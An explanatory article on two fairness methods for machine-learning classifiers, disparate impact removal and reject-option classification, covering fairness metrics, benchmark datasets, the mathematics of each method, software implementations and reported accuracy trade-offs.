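# Disparate impact removal combined with reject-option classification: what stacking two bias mitigations does to accuracy and fairness

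## What do these two methods try to correct?

Disparate impact removal (DIR) and reject-option classification (ROC) are meant to reduce differences in outcomes between groups of people when a computer model makes yes-or-no decisions about them. Lenders and employers use such models, known as classifiers, to screen applications, and some US courts use them to assess defendants. A classifier learns from records of past cases, and if men and women fared differently in those records, they will usually fare differently in its predictions too. Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve the problem, because other columns can reveal the same information. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give the example of postcodes, which can reveal race. DIR and ROC work at different stages, so a developer can apply both to the same classifier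 in sequence. This is known as stacking, and it can reduce accuracy more than either method alone.

A lender's model might approve 350 of 500 loan applicants (70%) from one group and 150 of 500 (30%) from another. To narrow this gap, the lender can use disparate impact removal (DIR) to change the data before training, so that income, years in a job and the other features (the columns the model learns from) reveal less about an applicant's group. Or it can leave the data and the model alone and use reject-option classification (ROC) to change some of the predictions in the cases the model is least sure about.

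Pre-processing methods change the data, in-processing methods change the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for unequal results, and post-processing methods change the predictions. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) point out in *AI Fairness 360* that which of these someone can use depends largely on what they have access to. For example, a lender that buys a finished model from a vendor can only use post-processing.

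Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reviewed 341 publications and counted 212 with in-processing methods, 123 with pre-processing and 56 with post-processing. Only 47 combined methods from different stages, and only a handful of those paired pre-processing with post-processing, as combining DIR with ROC does. ROC is the better known of the two among software engineers. ROC, but not DIR, is among the ten approaches that appear most often in the 95 studies covered by *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025).

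### Measuring the gap between groups

The lender's model gives each applicant a score, the estimated probability that the person belongs to the favourable class, in this case the people who will repay. A threshold, often 0.5, then turns the score into a yes or a no.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, that decisions should not depend on. It divides people into a privileged group, which receives the favourable outcome more often in the data, and an unprivileged group, which receives it less often. The lender's first group is the privileged one.

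Two measures compare the groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the favourable prediction. The statistical parity difference (SPD) subtracts one rate from the other, and the disparate impact ratio divides them:

SPD = unprivileged rate − privileged rate = 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40

Disparate impact ratio = unprivileged rate ÷ privileged rate = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

Parity means an SPD of 0 and a ratio of 1. Some authors, including Le Quy and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign of the SPD. The two measures can also give quite different impressions of the same decisions. If the lender approved only 7% of one group and 3% of the other, the ratio would still be 0.43, but the SPD would shrink to −0.04.

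The ratio takes its name from US employment law. Disparate treatment is intended or direct discrimination, such as a refusal to hire women. Disparate impact arises when a selection process that looks neutral has widely different outcomes for different groups, whatever the employer intended. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which introduced DIR, traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a Supreme Court case about a company that selected workers by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas.

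The usual numerical test is the four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines on employee selection. A group's selection rate should generally be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Four-fifths of 70% is 56%, so the lender's 30% falls far short. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies jointly adopted the guidelines in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The commission has since moved to rescind decades-old guidance on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Fairness researchers have adopted 0.8 as a lower limit for the ratio of selection rates, and they apply it to credit and other decisions as well as hiring.

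### Two kinds of accuracy

Closing the gap changes predictions, and some of the changed predictions will be wrong. How much performance appears to drop depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the labels, the outcomes recorded in the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (the share of people with a favourable label whom the model classifies favourably) and the true negative rate (the share of people with an unfavourable label whom it classifies unfavourably).

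Suppose 700 of the lender's 1,000 applicants would repay and 300 would default. The table compares a lenient threshold with the stricter one that produces the 500 approvals in the example.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of the 700 who would repay | 665 | 455 |
| Rejected, of the 300 who would default | 90 | 255 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 65% |
| True negative rate | 30% | 85% |
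| Accuracy | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 75.0% |

The lender turns away 210 more good customers and avoids 165 more bad loans when it moves to the strict threshold. Accuracy falls by 4.5 points because the new mistakes outnumber the corrections. Balanced accuracy rises by 12.5 points because each of the 300 defaulters counts for more than each of the 700 good customers.

Bellamy and colleagues set their thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, so their results do not directly show how many additional people a method misclassifies. Plain accuracy can also be misleading. In the Adult census data, described below, only about a quarter of people have a high income, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 75% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. Its SPD would be exactly 0, because it would select nobody from either group.

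### Fairness measures that use the labels

SPD and the disparate impact ratio ignore whether a prediction was correct. Three other common measures take the labels into account:

- Equal opportunity difference: the unprivileged group's true positive rate minus the privileged group's.
- Average odds difference: the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates (the share of people with an unfavourable label whom the model classifies favourably).
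- Theil index: a measure of how unevenly a model's errors spread benefits across individuals, where a person gets 2 for an undeserved favourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrongful refusal. It is 0 when everyone gets the same.

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) classes the Theil index as both a group and an individual fairness metric, since it measures unequal treatment within and between groups.

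A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In the Adult data, Bellamy and colleagues report an SPD of −0.1974 between women and men in the labels themselves. A model that predicted every label correctly would therefore have an SPD of about −0.20, even though its equal opportunity difference and average odds difference would both be 0. It could reach parity only by making mistakes. Women make up about a third of the records, so it would make the fewest mistakes by predicting a high income for an additional fifth of all women, which would misclassify about 6.5% of the whole dataset. The average odds difference would then no longer be 0.

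The same tension appears in practice, where models are far from perfect. In experiments on four standard datasets, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that existing methods shifted unfairness from one measure to another without improving all of them together. Hort and colleagues found that 45% of publications used only one fairness measure, so readers of those papers cannot tell whether improving that measure worsened another.

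### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on DIR and ROC comes from four public datasets. The figures in the table are from Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Usual protected attributes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | Sex, race, age | US, 1994 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a bank customer is a good or bad credit risk | Sex, age | Germany, 1973–1975 |
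| COMPAS | 7,214 | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years | Race, sex | US, 2013–2014 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a customer signs up for a term deposit | Age, marital status | Portugal, 2008–2013 |

The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk-assessment program that US courts use, and its records come from Broward County, Florida. The favourable label means that a person did not reoffend. Women are the privileged group by sex, though some readers may expect it to be men.

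The gap in the labels varies a good deal. In German Credit, 64.8% of women and 72.3% of men are labeled good risks, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the same people are grouped by age, the figures are 57.9% for those aged 25 or under and 72.8% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.795, which is just under the rule's 0.8 threshold.

German Credit is also very small. Bellamy and colleagues held back 30% of each dataset for testing, so the German Credit test set has 300 people, roughly 93 of them women. One changed decision moves the women's selection rate by more than a percentage point. Small differences between methods on this dataset may therefore be chance. Over 25 random splits, Bellamy and colleagues saw much wider variation on German Credit than on the larger datasets.

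Comparisons between methods are safest within a single paper, because papers that name the same dataset may use different records or group people differently. Dropping incomplete entries reduces Adult to 45,222 people. For COMPAS, Bellamy and colleagues used 6,167 records and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used 5,050. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) lists 30,488 records for Bank Marketing. Le Quy and colleagues divide German Credit customers at age 25, whereas *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. *FairRF* (2026) divides Bank Marketing customers at 25.

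Researchers use these four datasets largely out of habit. Of the 324 publications with experiments in the review by Hort and colleagues, 77% used Adult, 51% COMPAS, 30% German Credit and 12% Bank Marketing. Hort and colleagues also cite critics of the two most used datasets, who point out that a model's measured fairness on Adult depends on the income threshold, which is arbitrarily set at $50,000. Critics of COMPAS object to using criminal-justice records as a generic test without regard to how courts work.

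### What the labels record

Every accuracy figure for these datasets measures agreement with labels that may themselves be a product of discrimination. If employers in 1994 underpaid women, the Adult data record the lower pay as the correct answer. A model that predicts a high income for a woman labelled as low-income is then counted as wrong, even if she would have had a high income under fair pay. Recorded reoffending likewise depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. Feldman and colleagues argue in their original paper that lower accuracy may be desirable if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions.

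The loss of accuracy can still do harm. A loan that a borrower cannot repay hurts the borrower as well as the bank, and the data do not show which labels reflect discrimination and which reflect a real difference in risk. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether a three-point drop in accuracy on one of these datasets mostly does harm or mostly corrects for discrimination.

### The toolkit behind the experiments

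Most of the experiments use AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free Python library that IBM researchers released in 2018. The first version contained nine mitigation methods, including DIR and ROC, more than 71 measures of bias, and loaders for all four datasets. Das and colleagues compared 13 fairness libraries and found that AIF360 had the most stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Where to Intervene?* built on it as recently as July 2026.

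AIF360 makes stacking easy because every mitigation method in it takes in a dataset and returns one, and a set of predictions also counts as a dataset. A developer can pass the records through DIR, train a classifier on the result and run ROC on its predictions in a few lines of code. But the methods handle only two outcomes and two groups at a time, so a study of race on the Adult dataset typically compares white people with everyone else.

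## How does disparate impact removal change the data?

DIR changes the feature values so that every group has the same distribution of values, while keeping each person's rank within their group. Feldman and colleagues proposed it as part of a two-step procedure. The first step tests whether a dataset could lead to disparate impact. If it could, DIR repairs the data.

### Testing whether the features reveal the group

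In Feldman and colleagues' explanation of the test, Alice is an employer whose algorithm decides whom to hire. Bob has to check it for disparate impact using only the data, without seeing how the algorithm works. He tries to predict each applicant's protected attribute from the other columns. If nobody can make that prediction, Alice's algorithm cannot separate the groups either, so it has to select from them at similar rates.

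The measure of Bob's success is the balanced error rate (BER):

BER = ½ × (share of the privileged group that Bob places in the unprivileged group + share of the unprivileged group that he places in the privileged group)

A BER of 0 means Bob identifies everyone correctly. He would get 0.5 by tossing a coin or by always guessing the larger group, however large that group is.

Feldman and colleagues proved that a dataset allows decisions with a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less if and only if someone can predict the protected attribute from it with a BER of at most

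½ − β/8

where β is the share of the unprivileged group that receives the favourable decision.

In the proof, Bob guesses "privileged" for everyone who gets a yes and "unprivileged" for everyone who gets a no. The lender in the earlier example approves 70% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group, so this guess is wrong for 30% of each, and the BER is 0.30. The threshold is 0.5 − 0.30/8 = 0.4625, so the lender's decisions predict the group far better than the theorem requires. In general, if the ratio is 0.8 or less, the privileged group's selection rate is at least 1.25β, and the BER of the guess is at most ½ × (1 + β − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8. Conversely, anyone who can predict the group this well can build a decision rule with disparate impact by approving exactly the people the predictor places in the privileged group.

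The guarantee means little when β is small, because the threshold then approaches 0.5. With the lender's approval rates at 3% and 7%, for example, the threshold is about 0.496. To rule out disparate impact, Bob would have to show that no predictor can beat a coin toss by even half a percentage point, and a few hundred records are too few to show that. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many unprivileged applicants without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

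Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, expressed the same relationship in terms of how much the two groups' features overlap. They measured this with the total variation distance d, which is 0 when the groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. The lowest BER that any predictor can reach is ½ × (1 − d), and the disparate impact ratio of any decision rule is at least β/(β + d). To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, d has to be 0.075 or less when β is 30%, and 0.0075 or less when β is 3%.

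Bob has to use a real classifier, and a weak one may miss information that a stronger one would find. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes, and weighted it so that errors on both groups counted equally. They compared its BER with the disparate impact ratios of three classifiers on original and repaired versions of three datasets. Among the versions that passed the test, only a few had a ratio below 0.8, and those were only slightly below it.

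### Replacing values by rank

If a dataset fails the test, DIR repairs it one feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with the same value or a lower one.
2. For every rank, look up the value that each group has at that rank and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint. Together these medians form a new distribution, the median distribution.
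3. Give each person the value that the median distribution has at their rank.

As a formula, a person in group x with the value y receives

ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y))

where F_x turns a value into a rank within group x, and F_A⁻¹ turns a rank into a value of the median distribution A.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The median distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both scores become 475 + 2 × 75 = 625. The paper places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is nearer the 98th.

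The repair can also give different scores to people who started with the same one. A woman with 500 points is half a standard deviation below the women's mean, so her score falls to 437.5, while the man with 500 points rises to 625. DIR preserves how someone compares with their own group and removes the difference between the groups, whether that difference comes from discrimination or from something relevant to the decision. Texas uses a similar principle when it admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. Feldman and colleagues mention this policy as a case where the grouping attribute is the school.

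Disparate impact removal uses the median distribution to keep the changes to the data small. Of all the distributions the groups could share, the median has the smallest total earthmover distance from the groups' original distributions. Earthmover distance measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into another.

Disparate impact removal leaves the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the repaired data therefore still learns to predict the historical outcomes, including any gap between the groups, but the features no longer help it identify which group a person belongs to.

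### Repairing the data part of the way

Full repair can cost accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues added a repair level, λ, and two ways to apply it. Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the distance to its fully repaired value:

new value = (1 − λ) × y + λ × ȳ

The table applies this to the test scores.

| | Original (λ = 0) | Half repair (λ = 0.5) | Full repair (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
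| Woman with 750 | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Man with 500 | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Woman with 500 | 500 | 468.75 | 437.5 |

Geometric repair always keeps people in the same order within their group, but it can produce impossible values, such as 1.5 dependants.

Combinatorial repair avoids this by moving a person along a sorted list of existing values. The list U(r) contains the values that the different groups have at the person's rank r. If the person's own value has position ρ in that list, the new position is

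ρ′ = ⌊(1 − λ)ρ + λ/2⌋

Positions run from 0 to 1, ½ is the middle of the list, and the brackets mean rounding down to a position that exists. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues moved people through all the valid values of the feature. The drawback is that two people in the same group may swap places, because how far each person moves depends on the values available at their rank. Feldman and colleagues also conjecture, but could not prove, that the data become steadily fairer as λ rises under combinatorial repair.

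A partial repair can leave the groups fully distinguishable. Del Barrio and colleagues show this for geometric repair with two groups that do not overlap. Suppose one group's values lie evenly between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10. At λ = 0.9, the first group lies between 0.55 and 1.55 and the second between −1.55 and −0.55, so each value still reveals its group. The groups begin to overlap only when λ passes about 0.95.

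An alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired values with probability λ and otherwise leaves their record unchanged. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most 1 − λ, so λ = 0.9 guarantees a distance of 0.1 or less. The drawback is that two identical applicants from the same group can end up with different values, because chance decides whose record changes.

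### What the first experiments found

Feldman and colleagues tested DIR on Adult by sex, on German Credit by age (split at 25), and on the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They used 21 versions of each dataset: the original, plus ten geometric and ten combinatorial repairs with λ rising from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Before the repair, they removed every protected attribute and every feature without a natural order, and scaled the remaining features to between 0 and 1.

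Feldman and colleagues used three classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another. All three gave equal weight to the favourable and unfavourable labels. They measured performance with 1 − BER, which is the same as balanced accuracy, this time for predictions of the label.

All three datasets started with a disparate impact ratio below 0.8, and DIR could raise each ratio above that level. The loss of accuracy varied widely. With the support vector machine, full repair lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than guessing.

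Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the class decisions recorded in the two datasets, but they did not test this. Losing information about age seems unlikely to explain the whole fall on German Credit, because customers keep their rank on every feature within their age group. The test set was also small, with about 333 people from a single random split. The result does show that the modest loss on Adult does not reliably predict the loss on other datasets.

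Some partial repairs overshot parity and gave the unprivileged group a higher selection rate than the privileged group, which Feldman and colleagues regard as unfair to the majority. A higher λ therefore does not always bring the ratio closer to 1, so a user has to try several values. Geometric and combinatorial repair performed about equally well, so any changes of order under combinatorial repair did little visible harm.

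On Adult, they also repaired the data for sex and race together by ranking people within each of four groups, such as white women and non-white men. Balanced accuracy fell by about as much as it did in the separate repair that lowered it more, rather than by the sum of the two losses. They attribute this partly to the size of Adult, where even the smaller groups contain many people. A dataset such as German Credit would have far fewer people in each group.

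On Adult and German Credit, DIR was more accurate than three earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. Part of that advantage may be unrelated to the repair. The logistic regression used with DIR weighted the two labels equally, which may be why it was fairer and more accurate than the earlier work's logistic regression even before any repair.

### Information that survives the repair

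DIR repairs each feature separately, so the combination of features can still reveal the group. Suppose the people with the highest incomes have the largest savings in one group and the smallest in the other. After full repair, both groups have the same income distribution and the same savings distribution. A classifier can still tell the groups apart by checking whether a person ranks high on both features or on only one. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives a numerical example of the same problem, in which two variables are each unrelated to a third but together determine it.

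One solution is to repair the features one after another. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes a version by Johndrow and Lum that ranks people on the first feature within their group, then ranks them on the second among people in their group with the same value of the first, and so on. This removes the joint pattern, but each additional feature leaves fewer comparable people to rank. The 2025 paper adjusted each feature separately in its own application, despite the risk that the combination might still reveal the group.

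The remaining gap can be large. In an example for MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, a version of DIR for the MATLAB programming language, a model predicts high incomes in US census data from five numerical features. Full repair by race lowered accuracy only from 0.802 to 0.796. The selection rate for American Indian and Eskimo people rose from 42% of the rate for white people to 93%. For Black people it rose only from 61% to 67%, well short of four-fifths. MathWorks does not explain why, but possible reasons include joint patterns and differences between the training and test data. A later step such as ROC would have to close the remaining gap.

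DIR also needs features with a natural order, because it has to rank people. Adult's family relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex almost perfectly but can't be meaningfully ranked. Feldman and colleagues dropped all columns without a natural order. Their 74% starting point on Adult therefore excludes anything those columns could have contributed, and the two-point loss reflects only the repair.

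Features with few distinct values cause a milder problem. If half of a group has no dependants, those people are all tied, and it is unclear which rank each should have. Johndrow and Lum's method gives each of them a random rank from the range the tied value covers.

Finally, the repair requires knowing everyone's group, including each new applicant's. A score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 437.5 for a woman, so an employer who does not know the applicant's sex cannot repair the score. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the story of Alice and Bob, in which the law forbids Alice to use the protected attribute in her decisions.

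### Using DIR in software

AIF360 implements DIR as a class named DisparateImpactRemover. The class passes the data to a separate package, BlackBoxAuditing, which is listed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, as a sample implementation. BlackBoxAuditing can repair data for several protected attributes at once, but AIF360's class accepts only one. The default repair level is 1, which is a full repair.

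The class has a single working function, fit_transform, which calculates the repair and applies it to the same dataset. It does not store the training distributions. To repair test data, a developer has to call the function again, which ranks the test records against one another. According to AIF360's documentation, this matches the training repair only if each group's features have the same distribution in both datasets. The function is also no use for a single new applicant, because there is nobody to rank them against.

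AIF360 returns the protected column unchanged along with the repaired features, so the user must drop that column before training a classifier. Otherwise the classifier can use sex directly or reverse the repair, since a repaired score of 625 together with the value "man" corresponds to an original score of 500. MathWorks also advises against using the protected attribute as a predictor after the repair.

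In Holistic AI's source code, the disparate impact remover has a separate function for new data, but its fitting step learns nothing from the training data, so it too repairs each dataset using that dataset's own distributions. The MATLAB version stores the repair from the training data and can apply it to new data.

| | Stores the repair from the training data | Returns the protected column |
|---|---|---|
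| AIF360 | No | Yes |
| Holistic AI | No | No |
| MathWorks | Yes | Yes, if the data are in a table |

These details are easy to miss. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 20 bias mitigation tools in *BiMi Sheets*. For AIF360's version of DIR, they could not find a statement of the general approach, the types of groups covered or the notion of fairness. The software is also not changing quickly. Version 0.6.1, from April 2024, is the newest AIF360 release on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, and DepScope, which tracks software packages, still listed it as the latest in May 2026.

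### Repairing all the features together

Del Barrio and colleagues extended DIR to repair all numerical features at once. Later papers usually cite this work by its 2019 version, as Gordaliza and colleagues. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost here is the squared distance that each record moves. Both groups move to a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average distribution. It is the distribution ν that minimises

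π₀ × W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ × W²(μ₁, ν)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the feature distributions of the two groups, π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the data, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. For a single feature and two groups of equal size, this gives the same midpoint as Feldman and colleagues' method. If one group is smaller, its members have to move further.

Del Barrio and colleagues also proved that repairing the data raises the error of the best possible classifier by at most a constant times the square root of the minimised sum. The constant depends on how sharply the chance of a favourable label changes with the features. This limit supports choosing the barycenter, though the actual increase may be much smaller.

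Real groups rarely have the same number of people, so their records don't pair up one to one. Del Barrio and colleagues tried two solutions. The first averages each person's possible repaired records into one, which leaves small differences between the groups. The second keeps every possible repaired record as a weighted copy of the person, which makes the groups match exactly.

They tested both on the Adult dataset, using five numerical features and 2,500 test records, and compared them with feature-by-feature repair. One of their two classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

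| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Logistic regression: disparate impact ratio | Random forest: error | Random forest: disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Feature by feature | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| All together, one record per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| All together, weighted copies | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

When each person had one record, moving the features together was less accurate than feature-by-feature repair and no fairer. The version with weighted copies was the most accurate and the fairest, but it is hard to use for real decisions because the classifier might approve some of an applicant's copies and reject others. The confidence intervals for the ratios extend about 0.1 in each direction, so a ratio of 0.94 on this test set is compatible with parity.

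The losses for the random forest may also be exaggerated. Del Barrio and colleagues trained both classifiers on the original data and repaired only the test records, so the classifiers could not adapt to the repaired values.

In the same experiment, random repair brought the ratio up to 0.8 with less error than geometric repair. For logistic regression, random repair needed λ = 0.3 and had an error of 20.7%, while geometric repair needed λ = 0.55 and had an error of 21.4%. For the random forest, both needed λ = 0.5, with errors of 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. At higher repair levels, however, geometric repair produced better ratios for the random forest.

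In *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) try to make these repairs usable for people who were not in the original data. They also address the problem that a small group may have too few records to show its true distribution. Their method collects records from each group until it has enough by a statistical rule, then uses what it has learned to repair other records from the same population. They also measure how much the repair damages the data, so that a user can weigh damage against fairness.

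*A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) interpolates between the records that the original repair covered. A new loan applicant's values can then be repaired without recalculating the repair for the whole dataset, as long as the population has not changed. The paper applies the method to simulated data and German Credit. The method preserves a looser kind of order than DIR does, because there is no single way to rank people on several features at once. Someone's rank on an individual feature can therefore change.

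*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) departs further from the original method by testing a version that moves the labels along with the features. The repair can then change the recorded outcomes, which Feldman and colleagues deliberately left unchanged.

Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trained a neural network that can move records to any weighted average, or barycenter, of the groups, so a user can change how much each group counts without solving the problem again. In tests on fairness datasets, methods that calculated the barycenter directly from the records made predictions fairer but less accurate, while methods that used neural networks preserved accuracy but left more of the gap between groups.

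## How does reject-option classification reassign uncertain predictions?

Reject-option classification (ROC) adjusts the predictions of a trained model. It keeps confident predictions and reassigns uncertain ones by group, giving members of the unprivileged group the favourable outcome and members of the privileged group the unfavourable one. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced it in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification* (2012). ROC needs each person's score and group but not the features or the training data.

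### Why change the uncertain predictions?

The method rests on the hypothesis that human bias mostly affects decisions about people near the pass mark. A biased admissions committee, for example, can hardly turn down an outstanding woman. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) models a decision maker who first judges each person on merit, then adds a fixed bias b to the score of everyone in the privileged group and subtracts it from the score of everyone in the unprivileged group. If b is 0.1 and the pass mark is 0.5, a woman with a merit score of 0.55 ends up with 0.45 and fails, while a woman with a merit score of 0.8 ends up with 0.7 and still passes.

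If this model were exactly right and a classifier reproduced the biased scores, a pass mark of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men would restore the decisions that would have been made on merit alone. ROC applies this correction, with the margin m in place of b.

Nobody knows b, so Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from data without discrimination, if any exist, or asking an expert to examine the borderline cases. Users usually widen the margin until the gap between the groups closes. That margin equals b only if the same share of each group would have passed on merit.

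### One rule, two thresholds

ROC places a prediction in the critical region if the more likely of the two labels has a probability of at most θ:

max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ

Here p is the person's score, and θ lies between 0.5 and 1. With θ = 0.6, the critical region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Many people inside it keep their original prediction. For example, an unprivileged applicant with a score of 0.55 would have been approved anyway. Predictions change only for unprivileged applicants between 0.4 and 0.5, who are now approved, and privileged applicants between 0.5 and 0.6, who are now refused.

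The rule therefore amounts to a separate threshold for each group: 1 − θ for the unprivileged group and θ for the privileged group.

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang derive the same thresholds from the costs of different errors. An ordinary classifier treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. ROC assigns a cost of θ/(1 − θ) to wrongly refusing an unprivileged person and a cost of 1 to wrongly approving one. Approval is then the cheaper choice when

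p × θ/(1 − θ) > (1 − p) × 1

which simplifies to p > 1 − θ. For the privileged group the costs are the other way round, and approval is cheaper when p > θ.

| θ | Margin (m) | Threshold, unprivileged group | Threshold, privileged group | Cost ratio θ/(1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
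| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

At θ = 0.6, one kind of error counts 50% more than the other. At θ = 0.9, it counts nine times as much, and the rule approves an unprivileged applicant with an 11% chance of repaying while refusing a privileged applicant with an 89% chance.

Kamiran and colleagues point out that reversing the least certain predictions lowers expected accuracy less than reversing the same number of any others. If the scores are right, reversing a prediction at 0.55 lowers the chance that it is correct from 55% to 45%, while reversing one at 0.9 lowers it from 90% to 10%. However, reject-option classification is not always the most accurate way to reach parity, because it moves both groups' thresholds by the same amount, which is the best choice only when the groups are equally large.

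An online textbook chapter, *Post-processing Algorithms*, applies the rule to ten invented people with θ = 0.7. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 selects all six citizens and one of the four noncitizens. Two citizens, both scoring 0.66, and two noncitizens, scoring 0.44 and 0.32, fall in the critical region. ROC rejects these two citizens and selects these two noncitizens, so the selection rates become 4/6 and 3/4. The SPD goes from −0.75 to +0.08, slightly past parity, and the number of correct predictions falls from nine to seven. At θ = 0.67, the critical region would exclude the noncitizen at 0.32, and the SPD would be −0.17. With so few people, no value of θ gives exact parity.

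### Classifiers that do abstain

ROC gives everyone a decision, so its name is misleading. The name comes from an older kind of classifier that withholds a prediction when it is too uncertain and passes the case to a person or a better model. If withholding carries a small fixed penalty of 1 − θ and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, withholding has the lower expected penalty whenever the more likely label has a probability below θ. ROC uses the same test to find the uncertain cases, but then decides them by group without further review.

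*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) combines true abstention with parity. The user chooses what share of each group the classifier may leave undecided. The method then finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes among the decided cases while selecting from each group at the same rate. The band of undecided scores can differ in position and width between groups.

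Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on the Adult and German Credit datasets with sex as the protected attribute, leaving between 1% and 20% of cases undecided. On Adult, leaving a moderate share undecided was enough to match or exceed the original classifier's accuracy. On German Credit, 1% was enough, though results varied a good deal across the 20 repetitions. The comparison somewhat favors abstention, because accuracy and parity are measured only on the cases that the classifier decides. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that the method assumes people will decide the remaining cases accurately and fairly.

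Withholding predictions based on uncertainty alone can make unfairness worse. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to predict high incomes from US census data and withheld its least certain 20% of predictions. Accuracy on the rest rose from 78% to 83%. However, the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners fell for white men but rose for other groups. The gap in this error rate between white men and black women widened to 40 percentage points.

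### What the first experiments found

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang tested ROC on Adult and on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities used to predict violent crime, with race as the protected attribute. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine. As they raised θ from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap in selection rates shrank and was close to zero at about 0.9.

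The 2018 paper plots the same trade-off for Adult by sex. As θ rises, the gap falls from about 18 percentage points to zero, while accuracy stays between 81.5% and 86.5%. Reaching parity therefore lowered plain accuracy by less than five percentage points. Most of that loss came near the end, since the best version of the method still had an accuracy of 84.8% at an SPD of −0.05.

At the same SPD, the best earlier method that Kamiran and colleagues tested reached 84.5% accuracy on Adult, barely below theirs. Their method reached 79.2% on the 2001 Dutch census, compared with 78.1% for the best earlier method, and 77% on Communities and Crime, compared with 67%.

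The 2018 paper also describes ensemble rejection, which the authors had already presented in earlier work, and adds situational rejection:

- Ensemble rejection trains several classifiers and reassigns the people on whom they disagree. It works even if the classifiers produce no probabilities. Adding more varied classifiers creates more disagreement and so narrows the gap further.
- Situational rejection checks each person in the critical region against similar people from the other group. A woman receives the label that most of her nearest male neighbours have. This changes fewer predictions, so it may need a wider critical region to reach the same SPD.

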